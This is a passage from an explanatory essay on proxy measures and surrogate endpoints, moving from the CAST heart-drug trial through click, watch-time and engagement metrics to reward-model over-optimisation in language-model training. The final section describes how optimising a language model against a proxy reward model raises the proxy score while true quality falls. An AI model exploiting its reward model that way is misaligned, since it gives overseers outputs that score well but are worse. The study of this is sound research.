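The standard real example is drugs for irregular heartbeats. People with frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die than those without them. Encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so many doctors expected them to prevent deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that this reasoning contributed to a drug's approval, and that later trials found significantly more cardiac deaths among patients who took it.

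The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in 1987, tested the assumption by counting deaths. The trial's doctors first gave each patient a drug openly, to check that it suppressed most of the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded either to that drug or to a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew which. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989. Their full report of 1991 gives these counts after an average of ten months:

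| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

This is an unusually clear failure of a surrogate because, by design, every patient in the table had responded to treatment, so a failure to suppress the extra beats cannot explain the deaths. Most likely, the drugs prevented many harmless extra beats but sometimes directly triggered a fatal rhythm. Confounding may have contributed to the original error, since a badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death. The death counts establish the harm but do not distinguish between these explanations.

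*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) repeats a claim that flecainide, sold as Tambocor, killed more than 50,000 people. That number must be an extrapolation, because no trial followed nearly enough patients to count so many deaths. The 63 and 26 deaths are much better evidence.

Not every surrogate fails this badly. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) contrasts two drugs that American regulators approved based on surrogates. Jardiance lowered blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Aducanumab reduced visible plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but Hsiao and colleagues report that it had no effect on patient outcomes. The later results for Jardiance support the decision to approve it early, but they do not prove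 that lowering glucose prevented the deaths.

### Conditions that would justify a surrogate

The best-known test is Prentice's criterion, which Ross Prentice published in 1989. Buyse (2008) summarises it as three requirements: the treatment affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the outcome, and the surrogate "fully captures" the treatment's effect on the outcome. Full capture means that if we already know a person's surrogate value, also knowing whether they received the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome.

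The sensational headline fails this requirement. Rewriting the equations in terms of clicks gives *Y* = 1.2*C* − 1.7*T*. Among users with the same number of clicks, those who saw the sensational headline are 1.7 points less satisfied. An experiment that measured satisfaction as well as clicks would reveal the gap.

A small test for full capture may find no significant gap because it has too few users. Finding a gap also does not prove that the treatment has a direct effect. In the example where clicks waste time, the headline acts only through clicks, yet users with equal clicks differ by 2 points between the headlines. A user who clicked five times with the plain headline was more interested than one who clicked five times with the sensational headline, so users with equal clicks had unequal interest. Comparing people who happen to have the same surrogate value is therefore not equivalent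 to running an experiment that sets the value. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that the statistical model behind Prentice's criterion does not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* goes further and calls Prentice's criterion itself the fundamental problem. It discusses a calculation for breast-cancer trials in which, under that criterion, predictors of mortality would provide almost three times as much information about a treatment's effect on mortality as deaths themselves. The paper accepts the calculation as technically correct but rejects the strategy behind it. This is sensible, because a surrogate can seem more informative than the outcome only if the analyst has assumed in advance that the treatment cannot affect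 the outcome except through the surrogate.

Full capture also describes groups of people, so it does not guarantee that each person benefits. In an example by Ma and colleagues, the surrogate and the outcome can each be good or bad. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent with a bad surrogate and 75 per cent with a good one, with or without treatment, so the surrogate fully captures the effect. The treatment raises the overall share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but it does so by helping 26.5 per cent of people and harming 23.5 per cent. A change to a website could likewise raise average satisfaction while making nearly a quarter of users worse off.

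### The surrogate index

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors developed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome. It uses data from an experiment that includes the treatment and the short-term measures but ends too early to record the outcome. It also uses ordinary records that contain the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment.

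The analyst uses the ordinary records to estimate the average outcome for each combination of short-term measures. Applying that formula to each person in the experiment gives a predicted outcome, and the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people is the estimated treatment effect. The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- The experiment assigns the treatment at random, or at least independently of the outcome once the analyst takes people's earlier characteristics into account.
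- The short-term measures together capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, as in Prentice's criterion.
- People with the same short-term measures and earlier characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both sets of data.

With clicks as the only short-term measure, the index would predict that the sensational headline raises satisfaction by about 1.1 points. Suppose the site also records quick exits, which are visits that end within seconds. Suppose too, to keep the case simple, that every user who sees a sensational headline makes a quick exit and nobody else does. If the ordinary records contain both kinds of headline, the formula becomes 1.2 points per click minus 1.7 per quick exit. The prediction is then 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, which is correct.

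But if the older records contain only plain headlines, they contain no quick exits, and the analyst can't estimate how much harm a quick exit does. The formula would credit the new headline with 1.2 points. Adding more short-term measures therefore helps only if the records include people who experienced something like the new treatment. In a study of long-term earnings, Athey and her co-authors found that no single short-term measure was a valid surrogate but that a combination was. That result supports combining measures, but it doesn't show that a particular company's combination is complete.

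### Ordering conditions and what data can test

Sometimes an editor needs to know only whether a change does harm, not how large its effect is. Weaker conditions are enough for that. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, list three, which they credit to earlier work by Parast and others. Applied to clicks and satisfaction, they are:

- **Association:** within each group, users with more clicks tend to be more satisfied.
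- **Shift:** for every number of clicks, the share of users who exceed it is at least as high with the new headline as with the old one.
- **No remaining harm:** among users with equal clicks, those who saw the new headline are at least as satisfied as those who saw the old one.

Together, these conditions rule out an average loss in satisfaction. Giving users who saw the old headline the higher clicks of those who saw the new one cannot lower their average satisfaction, because more clicks go with more satisfaction. Replacing them with users who saw the new headline and have those same clicks cannot lower it either, because the conditions rule out harm at equal clicks. The sensational headline satisfies association and shift, but it leaves users 1.7 points less satisfied at equal clicks.

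A company can check the shift condition in any A/B test that records clicks, but the other two conditions require satisfaction data, and a study that had those data would not need a surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can test such conditions only in an earlier study that measured the outcome, and must assume that the relation has stayed the same when they apply the conditions to a new study. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment that violates one of them may still be beneficial.

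| Condition | Data that can test it |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The experiment's design and records |
| The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards | The new experiment |
| A higher surrogate goes with a better outcome in each group | An earlier experiment that measured the outcome |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect, or no harm remains | An earlier experiment that measured the outcome |
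| The relation is the same in the new experiment | None until the new outcomes arrive |
| The treatment harms no individual | None directly, since nobody experiences both versions at once; data can only give limits |

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that involve only observed data, which makes them testable in principle. But those data must include the outcome, so the problem of applying old results to a new treatment remains.

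Hsiao and colleagues suggest measuring how much the relation would have to change before the paradox appeared. They take the curves that link surrogate and outcome in the old study, generate many altered versions, and apply each to the surrogate values from the new study. The share of versions that imply harm is called the resilience probability, so a high value is a bad sign despite the name.

Suppose earlier experiments on headlines found a gain of 1.2 points per click and no gap at equal clicks. A new headline that adds one click would do harm only if it opened a gap of more than 1.2 points. An analyst who considered gaps of up to 1 point would call the surrogate safe, but would be wrong about the sensational headline, which has a gap of 1.7. The method makes the assumption explicit and easier to debate, but somebody still has to decide which changes are plausible.

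Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, consider many ways in which a person's two possible results might be related. Their method then chooses the way of using the surrogate that performs best in the worst case. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate points in the wrong direction, the method gives it a weight close to zero. Guarding against the worst case makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

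Researchers with data from many past trials can also check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more tend to improve the outcome more. The result can differ greatly from a comparison between people. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* notes that cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. Yet across 24 trials of one class of cancer drugs, the correlation between effects on tumour shrinkage and effects on survival was only 0.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89.

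### Exposure and the position of an item

Exposure, the chance that a person sees an item at all, also confounds logged counts. Similarly, patients with poor access to care have lower health costs than others who are equally ill, so costs are a misleading proxy for need.

Suppose a page lists ten articles. Of the users who open the page, 90 per cent see the article in the top slot and 18 per cent click on it. Of the same users, only 20 per cent see the article in slot ten and 10 per cent click on it.

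| | Top slot | Slot ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who see the article | 90% | 20% |
| Users who click on it | 18% | 10% |
| Clicks divided by exposure | 20% | 50% |

The top article gets almost twice as many clicks as the one in slot ten, but a far larger share of the people who saw the article in slot ten clicked on it. Researchers call this distortion position bias. It is hard to spot in ordinary logs because websites usually put the articles they expect to be best at the top. Position then correlates with quality as well as with clicks, and a poor article that the site once overrated can seem to deserve its place.

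To correct for exposure, a site needs to know how many users see each slot, which it can find out by sometimes swapping articles at random. If the top article gets 18 per cent of clicks in the top slot and 4 per cent in slot ten, users are 4.5 times as likely to see it at the top, provided that those who see it are equally likely to click it in both slots. These ratios are enough to rank the articles, so the site doesn't need to track users' eyes.

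### Inverse-propensity weighting

The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each click as 1 divided by the probability that a user saw the item (the propensity). A click in the top slot counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 clicks, and a click in slot ten counts as 1/0.2, or 5 clicks. For every 1,000 users, the top article's 180 clicks become 200 and the other article's 100 clicks become 500. These are the clicks we would expect if all 1,000 users had seen both.

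The weighting works because the exposure cancels out. If a user sees an item with probability *p* and clicks with probability *r* after seeing it, the chance of a logged click is *pr*. Each click counts as 1/*p*, so the average weighted count per user is *pr*/*p* = *r*. The average is correct for any *p* above zero, but individual estimates become erratic when *p* is small. The variance per user is *r*/*p* − *r*², which gives these typical errors for an article that half of its viewers would click on:

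| Share of users who see the article | Typical error of the estimate with 1,000 users |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 20% | 4.7 percentage points |
| 1% | 22 percentage points |

In the last row, the site expects only five clicks, and each one counts as 100, so one click more or less changes the estimate by 10 percentage points. If a site ranks thousands of rarely seen articles this way, many will reach the top by luck, which is the regressional Goodhart effect again.

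A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a maximum weight of 10, the typical error in the last row falls from 22 points to about 2. But the average estimate also falls, from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, so the cap replaces an erratic estimate with a stable one that is far too low. No weight can help with an article that nobody sees, so the site has to show it to some people to learn anything about it.

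The method also depends on estimating exposure correctly. If 40 per cent of users see slot ten, rather than the assumed 20, the article there has a click rate of 25 per cent, not 50. Users who see a top result may also click on it because they trust the site's ranking, and dividing by exposure doesn't remove that effect. Exposure may depend on interest too. If 50 employees know about an internal tool and 30 of them use it, the 60 per cent rate probably overstates the share who would use it if everyone knew, because the people who most needed the tool were the most likely to go looking for it.

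*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested standard corrections for bias in clicks on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by expert ratings of relevance. Even a perfect correction for exposure would show only how often people click an item when they see it. A misleading headline that half of those people click would still have a 50 per cent click rate after the correction.

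### Popularity feedback

Exposure becomes a bigger problem when a site uses past clicks to decide what people see next. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who see article A click on it, while 60 per cent of those who see article B do. By luck, A starts with six clicks and B with five. The site puts whichever article has more clicks in a slot that 90 per cent of users see and the other in a slot that 20 per cent see. For every 1,000 visitors, A gains about 270 clicks and B about 120. The worse article will probably stay ahead, and its lead will tend to grow as more people visit.

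The site could escape this loop by showing the articles in random order to a small share of visitors and comparing the articles using only those visitors' clicks. These visitors would sometimes see a worse ranking, but the site would learn that B is better.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) observed a similar process among real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 participants were invited to listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices, while others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Download counts were more unequal in these worlds than among participants without this information, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another.

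Songs that did best among participants without download information rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and songs that did worst rarely did well. The large differences between worlds were mainly among the songs in the middle. A popularity count may therefore separate excellent items from terrible ones but be nearly useless for ranking the many in between.

### Video length and watch time

Video services often use watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, but video length confounds it. A viewer who abandons a ten-minute video after two minutes adds 120 seconds of watch time, while one who finishes a 30-second video adds only 30, so ranking by watch time favours the abandoned video. Ranking by percentage watched reverses the order (20 per cent against 100 per cent), but favours short videos because they are easier to finish.

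It is better to compare watch time among videos of similar length. The two minutes may be less than what 70 per cent of viewers spend on a ten-minute video, while the 30 seconds may be more than what 80 per cent spend on a 30-second one. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes this comparison for the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The system groups videos by length, predicts where a user's watch time will fall within the group, and converts that position back into seconds. The paper reports that the system predicted watch time more accurately and increased viewing on the app.

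The results are good evidence that correcting for video length improves predictions of watch time, but they don't show that viewers were more satisfied, because the researchers judged success by viewing. Comparing only videos of similar length can also hide a real difference in usefulness. If a ten-minute lesson teaches people more than a 30-second clip, part of its longer watch time reflects its usefulness, and a score that removes the effect of length would lose that information. A service can find out how much to correct only by asking some viewers what they thought of videos of different lengths.

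## Models of users whose clicks do not reveal what they value

Even in a log corrected for exposure, a click looks the same whether the user mildly liked an item or loved it, and people sometimes click on things they later wish they had skipped. Theorists have modelled both problems, and some have tried to infer from users' behaviour what they value.

### Popular and niche items

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) modelled a platform that shows each user two items per round. The user picks one of them or does something else (the outside option). Most users moderately like popular items, while a small share love niche items. The platform can see what users pick, but not how much they value it.

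Users choose by the logit rule, a standard model of choice in economics. Each option has a fixed value to the user plus a random amount that averages zero and changes from round to round, and the user picks the option with the highest total. The rule assumes a distribution for the random amounts that makes the probability of picking an option equal to *e* raised to its fixed value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all options.

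Suppose a popular item has a value of 1 and the outside option a value of 0. If the platform shows two popular items, engagement, the chance that the user picks either of them, is

2*e* / (1 + 2*e*) = 5.44 / 6.44 = 0.845.

Utility is the average total value of whatever the user picks, including the outside option. Under the logit rule, it equals the natural logarithm of the same sum, ln(1 + 2*e*) = 1.86 per round. It exceeds 1 because users can pick whichever option suits their mood.

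Suppose a niche item is worth −1 to almost everyone, but one user in 100,000 values it at 100,000. These values are extreme, but they reproduce the published results.

| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement of ordinary users | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| Engagement of niche lovers | 0.845 | about 1 |
| Utility of ordinary users | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Utility of niche lovers | 1.86 | about 100,000 |
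| Average engagement | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| Average utility | 1.86 | 2.41 |

A platform that maximises engagement will always show two popular items. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers engagement by 0.09 for nearly everyone and raises it by 0.155 for a handful of people. The increase can't be larger, because engagement is a probability and can't exceed 1. Utility has no such limit, so the few people who love the niche item add one point to average utility, even though they are too rare to affect average engagement.

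Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose a policy called PEAR, which first shows each user a mix of popular and niche items. With the values above, a niche lover almost always takes the niche item, so the platform can switch anyone who doesn't to popular items. About 9 per cent of ordinary users take the niche item anyway and need another round, so ordinary users average about 1.1 rounds of exploration.

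The cost of exploring depends on how much the platform cares about later rounds. A discount factor of 0.99 means that each round counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so the first round makes up only 1 per cent of the total. A discount factor of 0 means that only the first round counts. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar report these changes compared with maximising engagement:

| Discount factor | Engagement | Utility |
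| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |

The patient platform loses a tenth of its engagement for about one round in a hundred, then shows each user the right items. The impatient platform also loses engagement when it explores, but it never uses what it learns. Utility still rises because users who love niche items see one in that round.

These percentages are averages over a very unequal population. In the example, ordinary users lose about 0.3 per cent of their utility at a discount factor of 0.99 and 24 per cent at a discount factor of 0. The whole gain goes to one person in 100,000, so it counts as an improvement only if we accept adding up value across people and believe that someone can value an item that much.

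The conflict also depends on niche lovers being very rare. If they made up more than about 0.6 per cent of users, with the same total value spread among them, a platform with a discount factor of 0.99 would explore even if it cared only about engagement, because the later engagement gained by identifying them would exceed the engagement lost by exploring. With one niche lover in a hundred users, PEAR would raise engagement by about 0.07 per cent. A platform that judges changes by a short experiment might still never discover this gain, much as popularity feedback keeps an underrated article hidden.

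The model also simplifies by having only two types of item and users who never form habits or regret a choice. These users always pick what is best for them at the time, so a click shows that the item was better for them than the alternatives, but not by how much.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the assumption that people choose what is best for them. They compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may have been unable to stop eating and hoped the host would take the bowl away. The host is relying on revealed preference, the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. The platform in their model makes the same mistake, even though it is trying to maximise its users' well-being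 rather than advertising revenue.

In the model, two selves share one user, who scrolls through a stream of items. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Three numbers describe the content:

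- **Value (*v*)** is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- **Span (*q*)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (*p*)** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, and we can set the value of that time at 1. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − 1 from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user on the platform for *p*/(1 − *p*) more items on average, each of which costs 1 and brings no benefit. So

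average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net utility = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if net utility would be negative. Take content with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, so that the user wants ten items and gains half a point from each. If the platform makes this content more moreish without changing anything else, the results are:

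| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | none, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then vanish, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to people quitting an addictive product "cold turkey". Measured engagement peaks just before the collapse, when the user gets almost no net utility. But a platform could also reach a session length of 15 by making content that people want for longer. With no moreishness and a span of 14/15, the user would want all 15 items, and net utility would be 7.5. An A/B test that recorded only session length could not distinguish this gain from one that leaves the user with almost nothing.

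Content that grabs attention may also be more enjoyable, so more moreish content isn't always worse. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Net utility then climbs from 5 to 6 as moreishness rises to 0.5 and the average session lengthens from 10 items to 11. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 18.6 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until moreishness reaches 0.5.

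Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must either be more moreish than the most useful content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without impulsive behaviour. Suppose that a good instructional video has a value of 3 and users want two on average, for a net utility of 4. A padded series has a value of 1.2 per video, but users need ten to learn the same thing, for a net utility of 2. Users therefore watch five times as many videos in the padded series but get half the net utility.

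They also prove that engagement is a nearly perfect guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. The values must be very close, however. Even if moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and values stay within 0.05 of 1.5, the theorem guarantees only that maximising engagement loses at most 1.08 points for a user whose best session lasts ten items and is worth about 5. Most of that possible loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over a long session.

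### When longer sessions are worth less

The model also predicts how utility varies between long and short sessions on the same platform. A company could check this by asking users about sessions they have just finished. A session could run long because the reflective self wanted many items or because the impulsive self kept going. If *p* is greater than *q*, impulse is the more likely explanation for a very long session, and beyond some length, longer sessions are worth less. If *q* is greater than *p*, longer sessions are eventually worth more. If the two are equal, longer sessions are worth more only when an item's value is more than twice the value of the user's time.

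Take valuable but very moreish content, with *v* = 4, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8. The formula that Kleinberg and colleagues derive gives these averages:

| Items in the session | Items the user wanted | Net utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

A company that found this pattern could conclude that its content is good in small amounts, and help people stop sooner. It would be wrong to conclude that the content is bad, because the average visit is worth 2 points.

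Asking users how much they meant to watch would give a more direct estimate of moreishness. If they meant to watch ten items on average but watched 14, the four unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.8. But minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal in itself, because unwanted viewing is also zero for people who never visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest ways to learn about moreishness from behaviour alone. A company can count how many people visit as well as how long they stay. As content becomes more moreish, people with the best alternatives to the platform stop visiting first, while the others stay longer, so average session length rises even as the number of visitors falls. The company can also insert a break into the stream. Users who still want more will carry on, but those kept there only by impulse will have a chance to leave, so many departures right after a break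 are a sign of high moreishness.

The number of items on offer also matters. If each suggested video has a 20 per cent chance of triggering an impulsive choice, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five will do so. More suggestions also give the reflective self a better selection, so in the examples the paper plots, engagement tends to peak at a higher number of suggestions than utility does. The paper also constructs a case where utility peaks at the higher number.

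The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate span or moreishness for any real platform. In its model, the user's reflective self foresees the average result of a visit and can refuse to come, so the platform can waste nearly all of the benefit but can't leave the user worse off, on average, than someone who never visits. Users lose that protection if they misjudge how long they will stay or if past use creates a habit, and the model leaves out both possibilities.

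### Inferring value from a trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer what users value from the mix of behaviours a platform already records. They treated whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and linked it to observed behaviour through an "anchor", one signal whose meaning they trusted. For Twitter notifications, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who presses it values the notification. They rejected the "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

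An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose that people who open a notification they don't value press the button 4 per cent of the time, and that people who value a notification never do. If users press it on only 1 per cent of the opened notifications that they also share, then they didn't value a quarter of those shared notifications and valued the rest. Repeating the calculation for replies, link clicks and viewing time shows how strongly each indicates value, so the platform doesn't have to choose the weights by hand.

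The calculation works only if the button provides information about value whatever else the user has done, and if pressing it does not cause any of the other behaviours. The button must also be equally reliable evidence of value whether or not the user opened the notification first. In the example, sharing must not itself make people less willing to press the button.

The 4 per cent figure is hard to obtain because the platform doesn't know which notifications people failed to value. Milli and colleagues estimated such rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this approach heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to win clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. In that case, the method could count some of the old proxy's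 errors as value.

They fitted the model to three days of Twitter notifications, in a study covering millions of users. The results depended heavily on which behaviours they allowed to influence the button:

| Behaviour | Inferred probability of value, without a link from opening to the button | With that link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
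| Lingering for more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Clicking a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

The model started from a 50 per cent chance that a user valued a notification, and its first version treated most engagement as a sign that the user did not. The researchers found that people often open a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often". Once they added a link between those two actions to the model, every behaviour they expected to be a good sign came out as one. The correction is sensible, but they improved the model partly by checking whether its answers looked right, so those answers can't also count as independent evidence that it is right.

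The percentages also depend on the starting value of 50 per cent, which the researchers chose because they only needed a scale for ranking items. These percentages don't show that users valued 65 per cent of the notifications they clicked.

The figure for replies illustrates what the anchor can miss. Milli and colleagues note at the start of their paper that people may reply to something because it makes them angry, yet their model treats a reply as strong evidence of value. The model can't distinguish someone who argues with a tweet and never presses "See less often" from a satisfied user. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred values with what users say in surveys, but don't do so. Researchers who later audited Twitter's timeline did ask users directly.

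### Return visits as a signal of value

People may scroll on impulse once they have opened an app, but returning over the following weeks is more likely to be a considered decision. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) built a model on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They object that the two-selves model only lets people visit or stay away, whereas real users visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are.

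In their model, every session temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns. If *d* is the time since a past session, that session adds

*a*₁*b*₁*e*^(−*b*₁*d*) + *a*₂*b*₂*e*^(−*b*₂*d*)

to the user's usual visiting rate. The first term is the impulsive pull of the session and the second is the effect of its utility. *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that each directly causes, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the speeds at which they fade. The method depends on the assumption that the impulsive pull fades faster, so that *b*₁ is larger than *b*₂.

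Suppose one session is purely impulsive and another purely useful, and each directly causes 0.4 extra visits. The impulsive session's effect halves about every eight hours, while the useful session's effect halves about every week.

| Extra visits | Impulsive session | Useful session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a day | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| After the first day | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

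Both sessions would lead to the same number of visits in a month, but the timing of those visits would differ. The method compares the content of many past sessions with the timing of later visits to estimate which features of content draw each user back briefly and which have a lasting effect. The platform can then rank items by the lasting effect alone. The paper proves that the two effects can be told apart with enough data and under mild conditions.

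The proof separates fast effects from slow ones, but it assumes that the slow ones reflect utility. A habit can also last for months, so the method could count it as utility, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction. The method could also underestimate the utility of a website that answers someone's tax question completely, because that person may not return for a year.

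*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) links return visits to value differently. In its model, people visit more often when past content was good enough to offset a natural decline in their visits, but extended use also wears out their interest. A fall in visits could therefore mean that the content was poor or that the user had seen too much of it. In the second case, the remedy would be a break.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. It recovered the difference between impulse and utility, and recommendations based on the estimated utility served the simulated users much better than those based on engagement. The results are evidence that the estimation works when impulsive effects fade faster, but the experiment couldn't test whether they do in real people.

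## Model-training and benchmark studies with a better measure of quality

Machine-learning researchers control the whole optimisation process, so they can train or rank models by a proxy score and then compare the result with a measure they have reason to trust more. Examples of such measures are the scores of a much larger model and the decisions of the software's maintainers.

### Over-optimising a reward model

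*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, introduced a design in 2022 that later studies followed. Tracking how quality changes during optimisation takes more human judgements than the researchers could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. At any point they could score the same answers with the gold model to see whether quality had improved.

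The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model step by step to make it more likely to write answers with high proxy scores.

They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* is

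KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

with natural logarithms. Choosing the best of *n* answers makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before, so the divergence cannot exceed log *n*. It is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas described the gain in gold score well. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, they are

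best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*).

Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors outweigh that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data.

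### Where quality peaks

The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is α − 2β*d*, so quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). This is half the gain predicted by extending the initial slope to the same point. The gain falls to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

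Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. These values are invented, but they show how slowly best-of-*n* approaches its peak and moves past it:

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring 72 per cent of the possible gain, and losing that gain would take 200 billion answers, which nobody would generate. Over-optimisation is a more practical danger in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the model as altered by the previous one and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

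Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to reach its peak gold score. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a slightly better gold score.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model could not make the gold score fall. The researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, such as much longer ones.

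The same shape appears when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one already in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Because these methods can exploit length, the researchers also tried correcting for it. The correction changed the results but did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

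### Larger reward models and more data

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, larger reward models gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew, so the main benefit of size was that quality held up longer under optimisation. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

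More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

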